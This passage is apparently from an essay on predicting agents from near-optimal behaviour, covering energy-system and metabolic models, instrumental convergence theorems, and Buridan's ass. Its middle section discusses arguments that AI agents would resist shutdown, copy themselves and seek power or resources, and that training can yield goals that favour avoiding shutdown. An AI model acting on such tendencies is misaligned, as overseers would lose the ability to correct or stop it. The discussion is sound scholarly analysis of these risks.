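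Neumann and Brown's model divided the European power system into 100 locations and a year into 4,380 two-hour periods. A linear program found the cheapest combination of wind, solar, gas, storage and transmission that would meet demand in every period. They solved it for emission cuts of 80%, 95% and 100% from 1990 levels. For each target, they then minimized and maximized the capacity of eight groups of technology, letting the total cost exceed the minimum by up to eight different limits, from 0.5% to 10%. This produced 384 near-optimal systems.

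The cheapest system with no emissions cost €246 billion a year and got 79% of its electricity from wind. Neumann and Brown found that many very different systems cost almost as much:

| Technology | Extra cost at which a zero-emission system can do without it |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 4% |
| Offshore wind | 7.5% |
| Solar | 10% |
| All wind | More than 10% |
| Hydrogen storage | More than 10% |
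| Some grid expansion | More than 10% |

Batteries weren't essential either. As with the hiker's two blankets, total wind capacity was more predictable than onshore or offshore capacity alone. At a tolerance of 0.5%, onshore wind could vary by about 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore wind by about 150, but the total by only about 100. Even at 10%, the system needed more than 500 gigawatts of wind, two thirds of the amount in the cheapest design. The size of the grid was much harder to predict. At the same tolerance, transmission capacity could be anything from slightly more than today's to almost double.

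The location of the equipment was less predictable than the amount. In another 1,584 runs, Neumann and Brown minimized and maximized capacities country by country. With a 95% emission cut, any single country could give up any one generation or storage technology for at most 5% extra cost, because its neighbors could make up for it.

In *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, Dubois and Ernst (2021) looked for conditions that every near-optimal solution must satisfy, such as a minimum total for a set of investments. They applied the method to transmission, storage and generation in Europe.

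Listing a separate range for each technology can still mislead, because the ranges don't show which choices are possible together. Some near-optimal designs for a zero-emission system have no onshore wind and others have no offshore wind, but every one needs at least one of the two. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) addresses this by fixing one technology, such as solar, at some point in its range and then finding the range that remains for wind. More recent work tries to map the whole near-optimal set. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of importing fuels made with electricity, encloses all designs within 10% of the lowest cost in a single geometric shape, so any point inside it is also a near-optimal design. *G-ORACLE* (2026) presents a faster geometric method for the same task.

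### A test against British history

These energy studies show what cheap power systems have in common, but not whether countries build them. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) tested this on British electricity from 1990 to 2014. She gave a cost-minimizing model the historical demand and, as far as records allowed, the historical costs, then compared its cheapest scenario with what happened.

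The real system cost 16% more than the cheapest scenario when she discounted future costs at 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. To check whether errors in the data could explain the difference, she varied the costs and demand at random in 500 runs for each discount rate. The real system still cost between 9% and 23% more over the whole period.

Trutnevyte then generated 500 near-optimal scenarios for each discount rate, and found that they spanned the real system's costs and emissions. This support for the procedure is weaker than it seems, because she had set the tolerance at the largest excess in her comparison, 23% for the lower discount rate, so the set was bound to be wide enough to include the real total cost. A forecaster in 1990 would have had to choose a tolerance without knowing the outcome. Even in 2004, a forecaster could easily have chosen 5%, since the excess cost up to then was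 about that much, and this would have excluded the system that Britain had built by 2014.

The wide tolerance also made the predictions vague. The capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts among the near-optimal scenarios. Trutnevyte concluded that one of them would match the real course of events only by luck, and recommended using them to find upper and lower bounds. The scenarios also don't show which outcomes are likely, because her sampling method favored extreme cases, many of which cost exactly the maximum that the tolerance allowed.

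Much of the excess cost had identifiable causes. Companies built more gas plants in the 1990s than in the cheapest scenario, partly because investors couldn't foresee the later rise in gas prices, which the model included. The regulator also wanted new companies to enter a market dominated by coal, and let electricity distributors charge customers for the cost of power from new gas plants, despite evidence that these plants might be more expensive than the ones they replaced. After 2005, climate policy led to renewable plants that minimizing cost alone would not have justified.

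Cost was therefore only one of several objectives, and no single agent was minimizing it. A predictor can compensate for a wrong objective by raising the tolerance, but this admits every policy that costs the same as the real one, including many that serve no one's goals. Adding the missing objective, such as competition or lower emissions, might allow a smaller tolerance and a narrower prediction. Trutnevyte suggested testing whether models with several objectives match history more closely.

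### Wrong maps and useless ranges

The predictor can also be wrong about which actions are possible. Segura, Mahadevan and colleagues (2008), in *Computational and Experimental Analysis of Redundancy in the Central Metabolism*, used flux variability analysis on the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens* and found 32 reactions that could vary without affecting growth. In the model, the cell had several interchangeable ways to convert between pyruvate and acetyl-CoA. But when the researchers deleted the gene for one of them, the mutant could no longer grow on acetate alone. They then tested normal cells for the activity of two alternative enzymes and detected none. The model's range of options was too wide because some of its routes did not work in the living cell.

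Imaginary options can also make a prediction too narrow. If the walker's map shows a tunnel that would shorten the trip to 12 steps, every near-optimal route on the map uses it, so the predictor will confidently expect the walker to go there. If the tunnel doesn't exist, the walker will go through the door as before. Leaving a real second door off the map makes the predictor certain that the walker will use the first door, when the walker could use either.

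Even with the right model, a predicted range can be correct but too wide to be of much use. Puchałka and colleagues (2008), in *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Pseudomonas putida KT2440 Metabolic Network*, compared predicted flux ranges with fluxes other researchers had estimated from labeled-carbon experiments. When they required maximum growth, most measurements agreed with the predictions, but some didn't. For example, the bacterium ran part of its glucose-processing pathway in reverse, which wastes energy. When they allowed growth to fall to 90% of the maximum, every measured flux fell within its range, but the ranges were on average more than three times as wide as the values at their centers. A range that wide around a flux of 10 would run from about −5 to 25, so you couldn't tell from it which way the reaction goes.

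Solving the two problems again without the constraint on value gives the feature's range over everything the agent could do. If that range is no wider than the original one, knowing that the agent optimizes has not narrowed the prediction. For instance, "the courier will cross the river" is certain only because every option in the table is a crossing.

Wide ranges can still show where to expect variation. Wintermute, Lieberman and Silver (2013), in *An objective function exploiting suboptimal solutions in metabolic networks*, sampled 3,000 lists of fluxes that gave *E. coli* at least 99% of its maximum growth. They compared how much each flux varied in the sample with how much the real flux varied across two collections of mutant bacteria. Fluxes that varied more in the sample tended to vary more in the mutants, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.87, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.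 These correlations concern differences between mutants, since the researchers had no measurements of individual normal cells.

A predictor who can't decide between several models of the agent's task can run the procedure on each. Planners do something similar to find power systems that can cope with different weather. *G-ORACLE* describes work that found the near-optimal designs for each of several historical weather years and kept only those that were near-optimal in every year. A predictor must instead keep every policy that is near-optimal under at least one model, because the agent may be following any of them. A feature is then certain only if every model gives the same value for both its minimum and its maximum.

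## Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

Finding shared features requires knowing the objective. A predictor who doesn't know it may still be able to predict some of the agent's behavior, because some means serve many different ends. For example, most travelers need money, wherever they are going. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence and have mainly used it to predict how advanced AI systems might behave.

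Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. As Clark (2026) recounts in *The Veto Variable*, Omohundro thought these behaviors would come from pursuing goals in general, so nobody would have to program them. Nick Bostrom listed five means that he argued would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. He concluded that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Later writers have often grouped these means as forms of power.

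### Left or right

Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to a single outcome, or right, where it can choose between two other outcomes. The predictor knows nothing about the agent's goal, so it treats the utility of each outcome as an independent, uniform draw from 0 to 1.

Let x be the utility of the outcome on the left and m the higher of the two utilities on the right. Both utilities on the right are below any given m with probability m², so m has probability density 2m. For a given m, x is lower with probability m. A strict optimizer therefore goes right with probability

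∫ 2m · m dm, from m = 0 to 1, = 2/3

Now suppose that differences of up to 0.1 don't matter to the agent. It must go right only if m exceeds x by more than 0.1, which has probability

∫ 2m(m − 0.1) dm, from m = 0.1 to 1, = 0.567

It must go left only if both utilities on the right are more than 0.1 below x, which has probability

∫ (x − 0.1)² dx, from x = 0.1 to 1, = 0.243

In the remaining 19.0% of cases, the tie-breaking rule decides. An agent that breaks every tie to the left will go right 56.7% of the time, and one that breaks every tie to the right will do so 75.7% of the time. The share of undecided cases grows quickly with the tolerance:

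| Tolerance | Must go right | Must go left | Tie-breaking rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% | 24.3% | 19.0% |
| 0.3 | 37.6% | 11.4% | 51.0% |

More outcomes on the right make the prediction stronger. With nine outcomes there, a strict optimizer goes right in 90% of cases, and an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 must go right in 80% of cases. Adding more outcomes can't raise the second figure above 90%, because in a tenth of cases the outcome on the left is worth more than 0.9, and nothing on the right can then beat it by more than 0.1.

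The two-thirds figure holds whenever the predictor has no reason to treat the three outcomes differently and exact ties have probability zero, because each outcome is then equally likely to be the best and two of them are on the right. The 19.0%, however, depends on how the utilities are distributed. If they were all between 0.45 and 0.55, the tie-breaking rule would decide every case. A predictor who doesn't know the goal can therefore work out which way agents tend to go without knowing how often the goal will determine the choice.

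### What "most" means in the theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of situations, receives a reward that depends on its current situation, and follows an optimal policy.

Suppose the agent can begin with action a or action a′. A policy's occupancy measure records only how often the agent visits each situation. Let F(a) be the set of occupancy measures for policies that begin with a, and define F(a′) likewise. F(a) contains a copy of F(a′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of situations turns every measure in F(a′) into one in F(a). This means that after a the agent can do everything it could have done after a′, but in different places. The theorem also requires that no other first action leads to any situation reachable after a or a′. Under these conditions,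 a is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with a′.

"Most" has a special meaning here. Take any reward function and make every possible version of it by reassigning the same rewards to different situations. Turner and colleagues call this set of versions an orbit. The theorem implies that in every orbit,

number of versions for which only a is optimal ≥ number for which only a′ is optimal

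The two numbers can be equal, so "most" may mean no more than half. If action a also leads to something useful that has no counterpart after a′, the first number is strictly larger in at least one orbit.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with Pac-Man. Going left leads to a ghost, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Four make it best to go right, and two make it best to go left and die. The paper also gives conditions under which the ratio must be at least n to 1 in every orbit, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only 1 to 1.

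This count doesn't include how much the agent would lose by taking the other action. If the utilities are 1, 0.95 and 0, going right is still optimal in four of the six versions. But an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 must go right in only two of the six, and its tie-breaking rule determines what it does in the other four.

The best-known application is to shutdown, which models of an agent's task often represent as a situation the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, and could instead settle in any of several other situations, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The agent's patience matters because, if it cares only about its next reward and the predictor treats all rewards alike, it is as likely to prefer a path with few later options as one with many.

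Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do from a given situation, averaged across many reward functions. They show by counterexample that optimal agents do not always tend toward more power. In their example, one action leads to a situation with a power of 3/4 and another to a situation with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 and the second with a probability of 2/3.

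Such tendencies also appear in agents that are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent's decision procedure only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. An agent that picks an outcome at random also qualifies, because it is more likely to land in the larger set. An agent does not qualify if it walks into the ghost whatever its settings, and a predictor who assumed the usual tendency would always be wrong about it.

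### Ranking options by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops the assumption that agents collect rewards over time. Its agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and care about the outcome at the end. Each path offers a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about by choosing well from then on.

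Tarsney calls an agent random if it maximizes expected utility, tosses a fair coin when options tie, and has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not change a utility function's probability, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must care about something with probability 1. A ranking of paths is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked of two paths as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to take the higher-ranked path, and absolutely convergent if it takes that path with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

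He considers four ways in which one path might give more power than another:

| What the more powerful path offers | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other path offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other path offers, with room to shift probability in any direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the other path offers after relabeling outcomes, and more | Weak |
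| Every lottery the other path offers after relabeling, with room to shift probability in any direction | Strict |

The left-or-right choice satisfies the condition for weak convergence, since relabeling the outcome on the left turns it into one of the outcomes on the right. A random agent is strictly more likely to go right, but extra options don't always have this effect. In Tarsney's example, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes A, B and C. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. The first gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the lottery for going up with A and B exchanged, and the second gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, so each direction has a probability of one half. Only agents that would have gone down anyway choose the second lottery.

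The prediction also depends on the agent breaking ties by coin toss. Suppose one path offers A or B, and another offers A, B or C. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, C is the best outcome a third of the time, and the agent must then take the second path. Otherwise the paths tie, and the agent takes the second path half the time, for a total of two thirds. An agent that breaks ties in favor of paths with fewer options, perhaps because they take less time to consider, would take the second path only a third of the time. Under absolute convergence there are no ties to break, because the more powerful path is better for every agent that cares about anything. An agent that ignores small differences could still decline that path if the gain were small enough.

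With some idealization, Tarsney's rankings cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. If a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, survival offers every lottery that death does. Similarly, an agent can always ignore free information. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one path rarely offers everything that another does.

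He also proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of paths. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first path lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first path, because ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. If the agent instead values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it prefers the second path, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

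Distributions over utility functions that meet all three of Tarsney's conditions can make either kind of agent almost certain, depending on the distribution. Whether a ranking puts one path above the other or declares them equal, some such distribution contradicts it. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about where the agent's goals come from. For example, if the four utilities are independent and uniform, the agent is equally likely to choose either path.

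Prediction becomes easier when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with this power could obtain every lottery available on any other path, so no expected-utility maximizer would prefer to be without it, leaving aside what it must give up to get it. Small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

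Suppose an agent can keep its current outcome, with a utility drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, or try to gain nearly absolute power. The attempt has an 80% chance of leading to an outcome worth about 1 and a 20% chance of leaving the agent with 0. Its expected utility is 0.8, so 80% of strict optimizers would try. With a tolerance of 0.1, 70% of agents must try, 10% must decline, and the tie-breaking rule decides for the other 20%. If the chance of failure were 80% instead, only 20% of strict optimizers would try. Tarsney expects convergence to be less helpful for predicting agents that live among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest cannot control everything.

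One person's power, in his sense, also need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, where each would accept any toppings another suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza.

### Biases without guarantees

Gallow reaches a more skeptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, partly because he lets agents care about what they do as well as how things end. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to interrupt the work to gather resources, even if this would lead to more digits later. If outcomes include the actions that led to them, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, so neither offers all the outcomes that the other does.

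Gallow assumes that the predictor has the same expectation of how well each possible world satisfies the agent's desires, and considers deviations above and below that expectation equally likely. He also assumes that learning how much the agent desires one world tells the predictor nothing about how much it desires another. Under these assumptions, each action in a single decision between two is equally likely to be the better one. With n actions, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, so the predictor must give each of three actions at least 25%.

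This agrees with the two-thirds figure for going right. Gallow's equal odds apply to complete plans, and the agent has three: go left, go right and take one outcome, or go right and take the other. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but two of the three plans begin by going right.

Gallow finds three biases. If desires follow a normal distribution, agents are somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. They are also more likely to keep their desires than to change them in many simple decisions, and more likely to take actions that allow more choices later. He illustrates the last bias with a game that offers a new prize every day and ends when the agent takes one. With 100 prizes, the agent will wait on the first day with probability 99%, because 99 of the 100 plans begin that way. The predictor can therefore be confident that the agent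 will wait on the first day, but has almost no idea which prize it will take, since each has only a 1% chance.

A bias toward more choices can lead an agent to risk its own death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop. Gallow concludes that the biases he identifies give only weak support to the prediction that a superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe.

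Tarsney replies that agents with preferences about their own actions might still lean toward power, because to a predictor who doesn't know an agent's goals, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a liking for it. The left-or-right choice supports this, although the lean becomes weaker. Suppose the agent is equally likely to like or dislike going right for its own sake, and this preference adds 0.5 to or subtracts 0.5 from the value of going right. The chance that it goes right then falls from 66.7% to 58.3%. If the preference is worth 1 or more, it outweighs everything else and the chance falls to 50%.

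Critics have also objected to Gallow's assumption of independence, because an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. Replying to commenters online, Gallow asked anyone who rejected his distribution to suggest another. Clark tries to avoid the problem by starting from persistence. If a goal takes time to achieve and the agent regards it as settled, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever the distribution of goals. But Clark concedes that a predictor who doesn't know the size of this effect has identified an incentive and can't yet predict what the agent will do.

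### From useful to likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who predict a catastrophe need a much stronger claim than the one they defend. They defend the plausible claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but their prediction requires that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The stronger claim doesn't follow, because agents have several goals and do not pursue everything that would help with one of them. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy all their rivals.

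One defense of the strong claim is that training may give AI systems goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that such cases usually involve very simple systems, and that language models understand human values much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it gave moral reasons for refusing. Its answer is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do, because a system can describe the right action and then take a different one.

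Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues prove too little. They prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

He then suggests replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so designers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. One might object that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. The left-or-right example has the same weakness. If the two outcomes on the right are so similar that they always have the same utility,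 the probability of going right falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so rearranging those goals reveals little about what it will do. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of shuffling the values the helper places on these outcomes would favor a crime. But people don't acquire their values through such shuffling, so this doesn't make the helper likely to commit one.

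Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others because designers try to specify good ones, but that versions that don't reward harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, go further by considering only goals that fit the agent's training. Suppose an agent never encountered shutdown in training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some new situation that the agent could visit repeatedly would not change any reward it received in training. If the agent cares enough about the future, the swap can turn a goal that favors shutdown into one that favors avoiding it. Training rewards alone therefore can't rule out goals that favor avoiding shutdown, although how likely the agent is to learn one depends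 on the training process.

A prediction from instrumental convergence describes a tendency across possible goals, whereas a shared feature belongs to every near-optimal policy for one known goal. If 300 agents with independently drawn goals each make the left-or-right choice once, about 200 should go right. If a single strict optimizer with a fixed goal makes the choice 300 times, it will almost surely go the same way every time, with a one-in-three chance that it always goes left. The two-thirds figure no longer applies if the predictor learns that the agent values the left outcome at 0.9 and those on the right at 0.5 and 0.2. Every optimal policy then goes left, and an agent with these values will still go left if it ignores only differences smaller than 0.4.

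## Telling a pick from a choice

If the agent in the left-or-right choice valued the best outcome on each side equally, a predictor who knew its goal still couldn't tell which way it would go. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether an agent in that position can act at all. Their usual example is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey standing midway between two identical piles of hay that starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

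### The history of the donkey

Aristotle used a similar example in *On the Heavens* in the fourth century BC. Anaximander had argued that the Earth stays still because the forces on it are equal in all directions. Aristotle thought this was as ridiculous as saying that a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, and stands between food and drink, must stay there until he dies. Aristotle was writing about physical forces. In the 11th century, the Persian theologian al-Ghazali applied the puzzle to choice. He imagined a man who longs for two identical dates but can have only one. The man will surely take one, so al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a quality that lets them differentiate between two similar things.

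Jean Buridan, a 14th-century French philosopher, held that a person must choose the greater good unless ignorance or some obstacle prevents it. If two courses seem equally good, he thought, the will can only suspend judgment until circumstances change. Later writers invented Buridan's donkey to mock this view.

Buridan would expect an agent facing a tie to wait. Al-Ghazali would expect it to take one of the options, but his theory gives no way to tell which. Leibniz agreed with Buridan that a perfectly balanced will could not decide, but thought that perceptions too faint to notice always tip the balance. If so, someone who knew what these perceptions were could predict every decision.

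Champagne (2015) sides with al-Ghazali in *Don't Be an Ass*, quoting him from Nicholas Rescher's history of the problem, *Choice without Preference*. He argues that if ties are real, nobody can fully predict even the most rational agent from its preferences and circumstances. He thinks philosophers who appeal to hidden differences between the options are protecting their assumption that reason always gives a single answer.

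### Picking and choosing

The standard terms for describing ties come from "Picking and Choosing," a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take, and pick when they take one without preferring it to the others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the paper's definition of choosing in *Picking vs. Choosing* and describes the paper as a major influence on his work.

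In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit illustrates the conditions for a pick with an example. Someone offers you a bowl of candies that you take to be identical. You may have only one, and you would rather have one than none. If you could have them all, you wouldn't need to select, and if you didn't care whether you had any, you might just leave. The candies don't have to be identical, as long as you have no preference among them.

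Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser considered supermarket shelves a typical place for picking. A shopper may have good reasons to choose soup instead of bread, and tomato soup instead of mushroom, but then has to pick from a row of identical cans. Someone who knows the shopper's tastes can predict the soup but not the can. Similarly, the courier chooses the bridges rather than the ferry on a calm morning and then picks one of the bridges.

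Leibniz denied that anyone could choose in such a case, because a choice needs a reason. Ullmann-Margalit quotes him, citing the *Theodicy*: "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice." One can reply that the shopper has a reason to take a can, since any of them would satisfy the wish for soup, and needs no further reason to take the third instead of the fourth. Going home without soup would be unreasonable, since the shopper prefers any of the cans to none. Ullmann-Margalit accepts part of Leibniz's point, because if choosing means acting on a preference, nobody chooses among identical candies. She therefore needs a separate word for what people do instead.

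A pick can still have a cause. *The Concept of Picking* describes the agent as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Elster suggested, for instance, that people may take whichever option catches their eye. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns the pick into a choice. But on the 1977 definition it remains a pick, because a shopper can reach for the can that catches the light without preferring it. A predictor who knew what caught the shopper's eye might be able to predict which can the shopper would take, though knowing the shopper's preferences would not help.

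Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also discussed picks between options that are not equally good. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes their example of two doors that look the same, one with treasure behind it. The agent has a great deal to gain from opening the right door, but no information that favors either one. A predictor who knows where the treasure is can't use this knowledge to predict which door the agent will open, because the agent doesn't know where it is.

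Important decisions can also be picks. Ullmann-Margalit warns against equating picking with trivial decisions, since a pick depends on evenly balanced reasons, which can occur when a lot is at stake. As Ben-Menahem notes, the 1977 paper suggests that picks may underlie some of the decisions that make people who they are. A predictor therefore can't assume that someone has a preference just because a decision matters to them.

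### When comparing costs more than it gains

Picking can also make sense when the agent could find a reason to prefer one option but the search would take too much effort. Ben-Menahem reports Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's example of someone who books a hotel without comparing the alternatives in detail.

Suppose each of two hotels is equally likely to be worth 90 or 100 points to a traveler, independently of the other. Picking one without looking gives 95 points on average. Comparing them and taking the better one gives 97.5, because the traveler ends up with 90 only if both hotels are worth 90. Comparing adds 2.5 points on average, so if it takes time and effort that the traveler values at 3 points, picking without looking is better.

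A predictor who has read all the reviews might know that one hotel is worth 100 to the traveler and the other 90, which makes the first clearly better. But a traveler who picks doesn't know about this difference and could book either hotel. To avoid confidently predicting the better hotel, the predictor has to include the time and effort of comparing in the traveler's objective.

This kind of tie disappears if comparing becomes easier or more valuable. If a website ranks the hotels by how well they suit the traveler, comparing them takes almost no effort, and the traveler will choose the better one. If each hotel could be worth 0 or 100, comparing them would be worth 25 points. Neither change would affect a shopper facing identical cans, because there is no difference to discover.

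### The small-improvement test

Some decisions stay open even after a careful comparison. Chang, in *Hard Choices*, asks you to imagine tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie to decide which tastes better to you right now. You may judge that neither does. To see whether they taste equally good, you add some whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If you still judge that neither dessert tastes better, you can reason as follows:

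1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. From steps 2 and 3, they are therefore not equally good.
5. The pie is therefore not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

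Leonard Savage had used a similar bonus in 1954 to tell preference from indifference in people's behavior. Chang credits Ronald de Sousa with the first version of the argument, in 1974. Chang requires every step to compare the options in the same respect, in this case taste. Adding a dollar to one dessert would not be a fair test, because money might have no bearing on which tastes better.

Chang concludes that the desserts are on a par, meaning that the difference between them favors neither but is not zero. The sorbet and the pie are delicious in different ways, whereas two bowls of the same sorbet don't differ in taste at all. Other philosophers, including Raz, have used the argument to show that some options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Chang rejects this explanation of hard choices, partly because people seem able to make such choices rationally, which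 Chang thinks would be impossible if the options could not be compared.

A predictor can turn the argument into a test by adding a small bonus to each option in turn and observing what the agent takes over repeated trials. The predictor has to try the bonus on both options, because someone who takes the pie with cream may have preferred pie even without the cream.

| What the agent takes | What the predictor can infer | Next prediction |
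|---|---|---|
| Whichever option has the bonus | It was indifferent, or had a preference smaller than the bonus | It will take any option that gains a similar advantage |
| The same option every time | It prefers that option by more than the bonus | It will take that option |
| Sometimes one and sometimes the other, wherever the bonus is | The options may be on a par or incomparable, or the bonus may be too small to matter | A larger bonus may be needed |

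The test can separate a habit from a preference. A courier who always takes the north bridge on calm mornings may do so out of habit or because they prefer it. If the courier is a strict optimizer with no preference between the bridges, a one-point bonus for using the south bridge will be enough to change the route. A courier who prefers the north bridge by more than a point will keep using it.

The last row of the table needs another check, in which the predictor offers the agent the same option with and without the bonus. If the agent sometimes takes plain pie over pie with cream, it doesn't notice the cream or doesn't care about it. If it always takes the pie with cream, but adding cream to the pie doesn't change how it chooses between pie and sorbet, then pie and sorbet are more likely to be on a par or incomparable.

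Even this result can come from an agent that is merely saving effort. A traveler can see that a room with free breakfast is better than the same room without it, but may not bother to compare it with a room in another hotel. Chang avoids the problem by asking about taste, which people can judge with some authority. A predictor could make the comparison easier for the agent, then see whether the bonus begins to affect the choice.

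Indifference supports more predictions than parity does. If the courier is indifferent between the bridges and prefers the north bridge to the ferry, the courier must also prefer the south bridge to the ferry. This reasoning fails when options are on a par. An agent might trade its pie with cream for the sorbet, then trade the sorbet for plain pie, and end up with something worse than it started with. A predictor who mistook parity for indifference would have ruled out this pair of trades.

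But parity has limits. Chang points out that a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. By varying the amounts, a predictor can find where the agent starts to take one dessert consistently, and make firm predictions beyond those amounts.

The bonus does not distinguish parity from incomparability, but the dispute between Chang and Raz suggests another thing to investigate, which is what the chooser wants. Raz imagines a pear and a banana that are incomparable as desserts, and argues that wanting the pear can still make it rational to take the pear. Chang replies that if the desire was relevant, it should already have counted in the comparison, and if it wasn't, Raz has switched to a different question. Whichever of them is right, a predictor who asks only about the merits of the fruit could miss the desire that determines the choice.

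### Why some decisions take too long

A predictor may also want to know when an agent will settle a near-tie. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that this can take arbitrarily long, because a device can't always make a discrete decision, such as left or right, within a fixed time when its input can vary continuously, as a position can.

Lamport's argument uses the donkey:

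1. Put one pile of hay at position 0 and the other at position 1. Let A\_t(x) be the position at time t of a donkey that started at x.
2. A donkey that starts at a pile stays there, so A\_t(0) = 0 and A\_t(1) = 1.
3. The donkey is a physical system, so A\_t(x) changes continuously with x. Its position at time t can't jump when its starting position changes by a tiny amount.
4. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 must pass through every value between them. Some starting positions therefore leave the donkey between the piles at time t, and continuity implies that there is a whole range of them.
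5. This is true for any t, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

The same argument applies to a driver who stops at a railroad crossing and must decide whether to cross before a train comes. A driver who arrives early enough will cross safely, and one who arrives after the train does will wait. If the car's position varies continuously with its arrival time, some arrival times in between put the car on the track when the train comes. In those cases, the driver could safely have crossed at once or waited, but took too long to decide.

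Lamport argues that giving the driver a default, such as the common suggestion to wait whenever it is hard to decide, doesn't solve the problem. The driver then has to decide whether it is too hard to decide, which is another discrete decision based on a continuous input. His argument doesn't depend on how the driver decides, so a cleverer procedure can't avoid the problem as long as the whole system remains continuous.

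A simple model shows why long delays are nonetheless rare. Suppose an agent begins at a distance x from the point of perfect balance, and moves away from it exponentially, so that its distance after time t is x·e^(t/τ). The constant τ sets the speed. If the agent has decided once it reaches a distance L, the decision takes

t = τ ln(L/x)

This time grows without bound as x approaches zero. But if x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to L, the average time is τ, and the chance that the agent is still undecided after time t is e^(−t/τ). This chance is about 1 in 22,000 after 10τ and about 1 in 485 million after 20τ.

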